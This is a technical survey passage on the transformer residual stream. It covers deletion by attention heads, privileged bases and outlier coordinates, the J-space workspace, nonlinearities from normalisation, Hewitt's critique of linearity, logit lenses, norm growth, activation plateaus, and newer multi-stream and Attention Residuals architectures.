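When the stream is crowded, training may favor components that delete what others have written. Elhage and colleagues suspected some neurons of managing the stream like memory. These neurons had output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights, so they read a direction and wrote its negative. Some attention heads attended mainly to the current token and had large negative eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$, which has a similar effect. The researchers cautioned that such components might delete information only under certain conditions, rather than routinely.

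Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed one case through GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream that Nanda had trained. To measure how much of a component's output $b$ remains in a later state of the stream $a$, they used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that all of $b$ remains, and 0 means that none does. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the first head's output.

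To check that the six heads were responding to the first head, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from what the six heads read when computing their values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. So the six heads delete the first head's output because they read it, not because they happen to write in the opposite direction.

This kind of deletion can mislead direct logit attribution, which credits each component with what it wrote even if a later component removed it. On ordinary text, the six heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution to the difference between the top two logits. Janiak and colleagues then built prompts to exploit the problem, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model correctly continues with "bottom". Direct logit attribution credits the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the head's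 attributed contribution hardly changed when they replaced its input with unrelated text, and 300 random texts gave the same result, so the head was not using the prompt to choose "bottom". Four other heads with high attributions lost much of their apparent contribution under the same test.

The researchers recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking attributions by intervening on the model. Their evidence for deletion is good, but it covers only one head in one small model. It also doesn't show that deletion serves to free up space, since they didn't test whether later components reuse the cleared direction.

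### Whether single coordinates mean anything

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues argued that even if features are directions, there is no reason to expect any of them to line up with the stream's coordinates, so coordinate 300, say, need not have a meaning of its own. Because the model works equally well with the stream's axes rotated, the architecture gives no set of axes special status. In the field's terms, the stream has no privileged basis. The neurons inside an MLP layer do have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

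Trained models do not fit this expectation. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in random directions, a large one would be spread thinly over all the coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

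Researchers measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. Randomly oriented features should give coordinates with a kurtosis of about 3. The real stream's kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the vectors at random, so the extreme values depended on the original axes.

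The outliers do not seem to come from layer normalisation, whose mean subtraction and separate scale for each coordinate depend on the axes. They remained when the researchers trained a model with a version that had neither. Rounding error, which could also depend on the axes because computers store each coordinate with limited precision, does not seem to explain them either. Rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original.

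When every layer of these rotated models used the same rotation, the outliers appeared in the coordinates that the layers computed with, but not in the stream itself. When each read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. They therefore seem to build up when many layers share the same axes during training.

That left Adam, the standard optimiser for training language models. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. The researchers blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had identified it by ruling out other causes. Their suspicion is supported by a small model trained with stochastic gradient descent, whose updates don't depend on the axes. That model does not develop the outliers.

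The 2021 argument is therefore correct about what the architecture can compute but wrong as a prediction about trained models. Nanda describes privilege as a spectrum. A privileged axis also need not be interpretable. The outliers show that some coordinates are unusual, but not what those coordinates represent.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made single coordinates of the stream interpretable by changing how the model is trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the stream.

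In one of their models, a single coordinate carries a message from one component to another. The model must close a list with either one bracket or two. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to coordinates 759, 826 and 1711. An attention head combines these, averages the result over the text so far and writes it to coordinate 1249, which therefore tracks how deeply the lists are nested. A later head reads that coordinate and, if the value is high enough, writes to coordinate 1079, which favours the double bracket.

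The explanation also predicts that a longer list will dilute the signal, because the first head takes an average. The model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, as did ordinary dense models of similar ability.

Across 20 simple tasks, the smallest circuits that Gao and colleagues could extract from their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with the same loss. But the sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori, which found that small, readable circuits in such models can misrepresent what the model does. Gao and colleagues' result shows that coordinates can serve as channels when training encourages it, but not that they do so in ordinary models.

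### How much of the stream later layers use widely

Many components may read the same information from the residual stream, or many pairs of components may each use their own small part of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides evidence on the balance between these two ways of sharing the stream in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

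For each token in the vocabulary, researchers looked for a direction in the stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They estimated how a small change in the stream affects the final state at the same position and at later ones, averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, and combined the average with the unembedding to get one direction per token at each layer. The J-space is their name for the set of points that can be made by combining a few of these directions.

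In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the stream, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Yet the next MLP layer's output is up to about ten times larger for one of these directions than for a random direction. The directions that single neurons write along produce no larger an output than random ones. A small set of attention heads copies J-space content between positions. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the top 1% of heads for this copying, 67% of the 25 highest-ranked tokens in the J-space readout remained at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they disabled random heads.

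Another experiment suggests what the rest of the stream does. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The information needed to keep writing in Spanish must therefore reach later layers by another route.

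These results suggest that a small part of the stream's content is available to many later components, while most of it serves narrower purposes. However, variance doesn't measure the number of features, and a feature that varies little can still matter a great deal. The method also selects directions by their average effect on the output, which probably explains some of the extra response from later layers. Gurnee and colleagues also found that, among features from a separate method, those most closely aligned with the J-space produced the strongest responses, but this comparison still uses the J-space to sort the features.

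Nanda offers a reason for the division in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. After "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves the concept "basketball" before the text shows whether sport is relevant. Many circuits might produce this concept and many others might need it, so it is efficient for them to share one direction. If only one circuit reads another's output, the two may use a direction of their own. The narrow channels that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 small could be examples of this.

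Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some such shared space, but he isn't convinced by every detail of the paper's account of that space's structure, which includes the measurements of capacity and of later layers' responses. He and two junior researchers reproduced several of the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, though the boundaries between groups of layers were less clear and the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. He thinks experimental error or the model's weaker abilities could explain those failures. He doesn't report replicating the 10% figure or the tenfold response, so the evidence for both still comes from Anthropic's own models.

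## Nonlinear steps, critics and newer architectures

The residual stream is a sum, but the components that read it are nonlinear because of the MLP's activation function, the attention softmax and the division in layer normalisation. The same change in the stream therefore has different effects on the output in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts to measure these effects, whereas one prompt would be enough if the transformer were linear.

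An MLP neuron passes its input through a function such as GeLU, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero. Virtual weights cannot extend through this nonlinear function, so Elhage and colleagues expected that researchers would have to work out what each neuron represents. The last MLP layer is easier to analyse because its activations affect the logits linearly, apart from the final normalisation.

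In an attention head, equal increases in a score have unequal effects on the attention weight. If a head can attend to only two positions and their scores are equal, each gets a weight of 0.5. Raising one score by 2 increases that position's weight to 0.88, and raising the score by another 2 increases the weight only to 0.98.

### The division in layer normalisation

The division affects every component, since they all read the normalised stream. Many recent models divide the stream by its root mean square without first subtracting the mean. For a two-dimensional stream in the state (3, 4), the root mean square is √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.54, so the components read (0.85, 1.13). If a component then raises the second entry to 8, the root mean square becomes 6.04 and later components read (0.50, 1.32). The first entry they read is about 40% smaller, although its value in the stream is still 3.

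The effect is this large because the toy stream has only two entries of similar size. Suppose one component's output in a wide stream is perpendicular to everything else and makes up 1% of the stream's squared length. Doubling that output would shrink the other readings by about 1.5%.

In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues folded the linear parts of normalisation into the neighbouring weights and treated the remaining scale factor as a variable weight on every path that passes through that normalisation step. A path is a route from embedding to logits through particular heads. They admitted that this makes it hard to compare paths through different layers, including virtual attention heads built from heads in different layers. They also suggested training models with batch normalisation, which uses a fixed scale after training and so can be folded into the weights completely.

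Barez and colleagues defend the additive picture on similar grounds, since the factor is a single number for any fixed input. Direct logit attribution relies on the same idea. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, keeps the standard deviation at its value from the actual run, so the components' contributions sum to approximately the correct logit.

Freezing the rescaling factor works for describing a completed run. But ablating a component or adding a vector changes the input, and therefore the factor. In the example above, if the second entry rose to 8, the first reading would stay at 0.85 with the factor frozen, but the actual value would be 0.50.

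### Hewitt's criticism

John Hewitt, in the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects to calling the stream linear and asks what it is supposed to be linear in. Hewitt first accepts that the state of the stream is the sum of all the layer outputs so far, written $h = \mathcal{H}\mathbf{1}$, where the columns of the matrix $\mathcal{H}$ are those outputs and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

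Now suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream partway through the model. One might hope that a later state becomes $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1} + v$, or at least $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1} + f(v)$ for some simple $f$. Neither is true, because every layer after that point computes its output from the changed stream. The later state is

$$h' = \mathcal{H}'\mathbf{1} + v,$$

where all the later columns of $\mathcal{H}'$ differ from those of $\mathcal{H}$ in ways that depend nonlinearly on $v$. Hewitt mainly blames the MLPs and normalisation, and adds that attention also brings in information from other positions.

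A network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, because its state is also a weighted sum of all the earlier outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest. Hewitt argues that if the sum makes a transformer linear, then every neural network is linear. Starting with a linear step doesn't make a layer linear either, since what follows can be almost any function.

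Hewitt's criticism applies to two popular methods, the logit lens and steering (adding a vector to the stream to change the model's behaviour). The architecture would justify them only if the middle of the model were linearly related to the end. Hewitt therefore wants researchers to judge both methods by their results. He accepts that many of them are interesting, and suggests that residual connections may help training find functions in which added vectors have roughly predictable effects.

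### How much of the linear picture survives

Hewitt is right about effects that run through several layers, but virtual weights cover only the direct step from one layer's output to another's input, which is exact apart from normalisation. The comparison with a network without residual connections is also a weaker objection here. In a transformer, layer 4's output has a weight of one in layer 9's input. Without residual connections that weight is zero, so there is no direct connection to calculate.

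The objection to linear reading is strongest for whole MLP layers. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons reading a 768-dimensional stream, so together they can respond to any direction, and knowing that they read linearly doesn't rule out any information the layer might use. By contrast, an attention head's values depend on only 64 dimensions. The head can't copy anything that lies entirely in the other 704, and its weights show which those are.

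Attention-only models are closer to linear. If a researcher records the attention patterns and normalisation factors and holds them fixed, every head applies a fixed matrix, so adding $v$ changes the output by a fixed matrix times $v$. This is why Elhage and colleagues could split their small models into separate paths. In an ordinary run, though, adding $v$ would also change the attention patterns, and a model with MLP layers isn't linear even when the patterns are fixed.

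Part of Hewitt's objection to linear writing depends on a formula that doesn't fit GPT-2. The note defines an MLP layer as $\mathrm{Norm}(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x))$, which normalises the layer's output. GPT-2 normalises the input instead, so its MLP layers compute $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 \mathrm{Norm}(x))$. Such a layer adds its neurons' output vectors to the stream, each multiplied by the neuron's activation, along with a constant offset. Hewitt's objection does apply to some newer designs that normalise the output, including Peri-Norm, which *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists among the methods for limiting the growth of the stream.

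### Lenses

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) derives it from the sum. If $h_l$ is the state at a middle layer, the model's logits are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_l + \sum_{\text{later blocks}} f_k\Big),$$

where $f_k$ is the output of a later block, LN is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The lens drops the sum over later blocks, so it shows what the model would predict if they added nothing. That is exact for a truncated model. To learn something about the full model from it, one has to assume that later blocks mostly build on the prediction that is already there.

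Belrose and colleagues (2023) developed the tuned lens, which first applies a learned linear map plus a constant to the state. Both are fitted separately for each layer to predict the model's final output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that the tuned lens's predictions at middle layers are better calibrated than the logit lens's. This suggests that the same information lies along different directions at different layers.

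That would be a problem for virtual weights between distant layers. Suppose the layers in between gradually re-encode a feature that layer 2 wrote. A neuron in layer 21 may then read the new direction, and its virtual weight from layer 2 will be close to zero even though layer 2's information reaches it. The virtual weight would miss most of the communication because it measures only the direct connection.

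But the tuned lens may also do better because it has learned what later layers usually add. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* therefore uses the plain logit lens to measure how close each state already is to one that gives the answer directly.

The newer J-lens uses the average effect that small changes in the stream have on the final state. Gurnee and colleagues used the same measurement to define the J-space. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a viewer that applies two lenses at every layer and position. Users can also edit the state at any of these points and rerun the model to test a lens reading.

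Researchers have used lenses to argue that multilingual models use English internally when processing other languages, and that models work out the intermediate step of a two-step question internally. *What do your logits know?* reports that lens readings have also contained facts a model had been told not to reveal. These findings are the kind of support Hewitt asks for, because they don't depend on the architecture being linear.

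### Growth of the stream with depth

The vectors in the stream usually get longer from layer to layer. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner (2023) measured growth of about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which is about fivefold in total. If later layers leave a vector written by layer 5 unchanged, normalisation therefore reduces it to about a fifth of its original strength by layer 41.

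Heimersheim and Turner's preferred explanation is that overshadowing old information with something slightly larger is easier than deleting it. To delete a vector, a component must write its exact negative, but it reads only the normalised stream, which doesn't show the vector's original length. Janiak and colleagues did find deletion in GELU-4L, so cancelling is still possible, at least early in a small model. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the stream even shrinks at certain layers, and Heimersheim and Turner suggest that these models may have learned to predict the normalisation factor.

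Much of the growth in GPT-2 XL seems to be built into the weights. The size of the attention heads' $W_{OV}$ matrices increases with depth at about the same rate as the heads' outputs. When the researchers fed random normalised vectors to the MLP layers, the outputs grew at the observed rate between layers 30 and 43. However, these outputs were much larger than those on real text, and the researchers say they don't fully understand the mechanism.

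*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason for later layers to write longer vectors. If $L$ layers have each added an independent vector of length 1, the stream's length is about $\sqrt{L}$, so the next layer needs to write a vector of about that length to overwrite what is there. However, Heimersheim and Turner found that uncorrelated outputs would produce much less growth than they observed in GPT-2 XL, so its layers must be writing partly in the direction the stream already points.

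*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that a layer's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length. Growth of the whole vector therefore hardly matters to the next layer. The paper adds that a single coordinate can become very large without much changing what the next block computes. This is true once the coordinate already dominates the vector, because further growth then barely changes the normalised vector. It isn't true in general, because enlarging one coordinate changes the vector's direction, as the example of (3, 4) shows.

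### Activation plateaus

Researchers can move the stream gradually from its state on one text to its state on another and watch the output. *Activation Plateaus* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the output barely changing for most of the way and then switching suddenly. In a linear model, the output would change steadily.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, describe the same behaviour as a set of regions. Small changes to the residual stream have little effect on the output within a region but a large effect at a boundary. The regions emerge during training and become sharper with more training and in larger models, which is evidence against the idea that larger models will behave more linearly.

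Plateaus complicate steering because doubling an added vector may do nothing, or may push the stream over a boundary and change the output completely. They are also a problem for methods based on small changes, including the J-lens, because a tiny step in the middle of a plateau has almost no effect even if a larger step in the same direction would change the output. But plateaus might help the model tolerate superposition, since small errors from interference would rarely change the output.

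### Several parallel streams

All of this leaves the sum itself intact. Two newer designs change it, and large released models now use both.

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, give each token position $n$ parallel streams instead of one. The streams form the rows of a matrix $X_l$. Each layer $\mathcal{F}_l$ computes an output $y_l$ from them and then updates them:

$$y_l = \mathcal{F}_l(A_l X_l), \qquad X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,y_l.$$

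$A_l$ combines the streams into one input vector for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. With one stream and all three set to 1, this is the ordinary residual update.

The mixing matrices multiply from layer to layer, so amplification can compound. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the combined mixing in a model with 27 billion parameters could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times, and training became unstable. Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires the entries of $B_l$ to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. Products of such matrices have the same property, so mixing can't amplify the signal at any depth. With four streams, the design adds 6.7% to training time.

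Because the columns of $B_l$ add up to 1, mixing moves information between the streams without changing their total. The total, $\mathbf{1}^{\top}X_l$, therefore still follows an additive rule:

$$\mathbf{1}^{\top}X_{l+1} = \mathbf{1}^{\top}X_l + (\mathbf{1}^{\top}C_l)\,y_l.$$

But layers don't read the total. They read the combination that $A_l$ selects, so what a later layer $m$ receives from an earlier layer $i$ depends on all the mixing in between. The virtual weights between the two layers become

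$$\big(A_m B_{m-1}\cdots B_{i+1}\,C_i\big)\; W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}.$$

The part in brackets is a single number. Mixing acts across streams, not across the dimensions within a stream, so it changes only the strength of the connection between layers and not how the directions they read and write match up.

For example, suppose there are two streams, an early layer writes only to the second, and later layers read only the first. If each mixing step moves a tenth of each stream into the other, the next layer receives none of the early layer's output, and the layer after that receives a tenth. A researcher can't calculate that fraction from the output and input weights alone. In the version that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, the model calculates $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ from the current state of the streams, so the strength of a connection varies from token to token.

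DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash, released on April 24, 2026 according to their model card (DeepSeek, 2026), both use this design. Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, reports that each has four streams, with 7,168 dimensions per stream in Pro and 4,096 in Flash. Both models copy the embedding into all four streams at the start and combine the streams into one vector for the unembedding at the end. DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash also has four streams, as does GLM-5.3-Flash, which Raschka lists among related models in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

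Most interpretability methods assume a single stream, as Peng, Rai and colleagues point out in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026). They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, set two streams to zero at a time and then restored one of them. After they zeroed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 undid 67%, although the streams' contents looked similar. The streams are therefore partly redundant but not interchangeable. However, the model answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, and better-trained models may divide information between streams differently.

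### Learned weights over earlier layers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, start from the growth of the stream. In an ordinary transformer every earlier output enters the sum with a weight of one, and each layer's share shrinks as the sum grows. Their design has each layer choose its own weights. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer $l$ as

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_{l-1}^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\big(q_{l-1}^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}.$$

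Here $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, RMSNorm normalises by the root mean square, and $q_{l-1}$ is a learned vector for layer $l$. The calculation resembles attention, except that it compares layers at one position instead of positions at one layer.

The virtual weights between layers $i$ and $l$ become $\alpha_{l,i}\,W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$, which again vary from token to token. Because the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ add up to 1 across sources, a layer can take more from one source only by taking less from the others. The full version also has no running sum that later layers inherit, so a steering vector added to one layer's input can affect later layers only through that layer's output.

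Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so in practice models use a version called Block AttnRes. Within a block of layers, it adds up outputs as an ordinary residual stream does. It applies learned weights only to the embedding, the completed blocks and the current partial sum. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a block contains eight layers, counting attention and MLP-type layers separately.

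Kimi (2026) lists Attention Residuals as one of two architectural updates behind Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters whose weights have been public since July 2026. According to Raschka, Attention Residuals add about 4% overhead in training and 2% at inference, and improve performance slightly but consistently.

Attention Residuals are appealing for interpretability because their weights show how much each layer takes from each source. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested whether a source's weight reflects how much the model's answer depends on that source. The test ran a 600-million-parameter Block AttnRes model on 200 artificial prompts that ask for the value paired with a given key. Javadov removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and measured how much the log probability of the correct answer fell.

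| Source | Average weight in attention layers | Fall when removed there | Average weight in MLP layers | Fall when removed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Older completed blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Latest completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the MLP layers, the embedding has less than half the weight of the current block but about five times the effect. The latest completed block gets almost a tenth of the weight but has no detectable effect. The test measures only whether the model relies on that route, so the block may still carry information that the model can get elsewhere. The model answered just over half the prompts correctly, so larger models such as Kimi K3 may use their sources differently.
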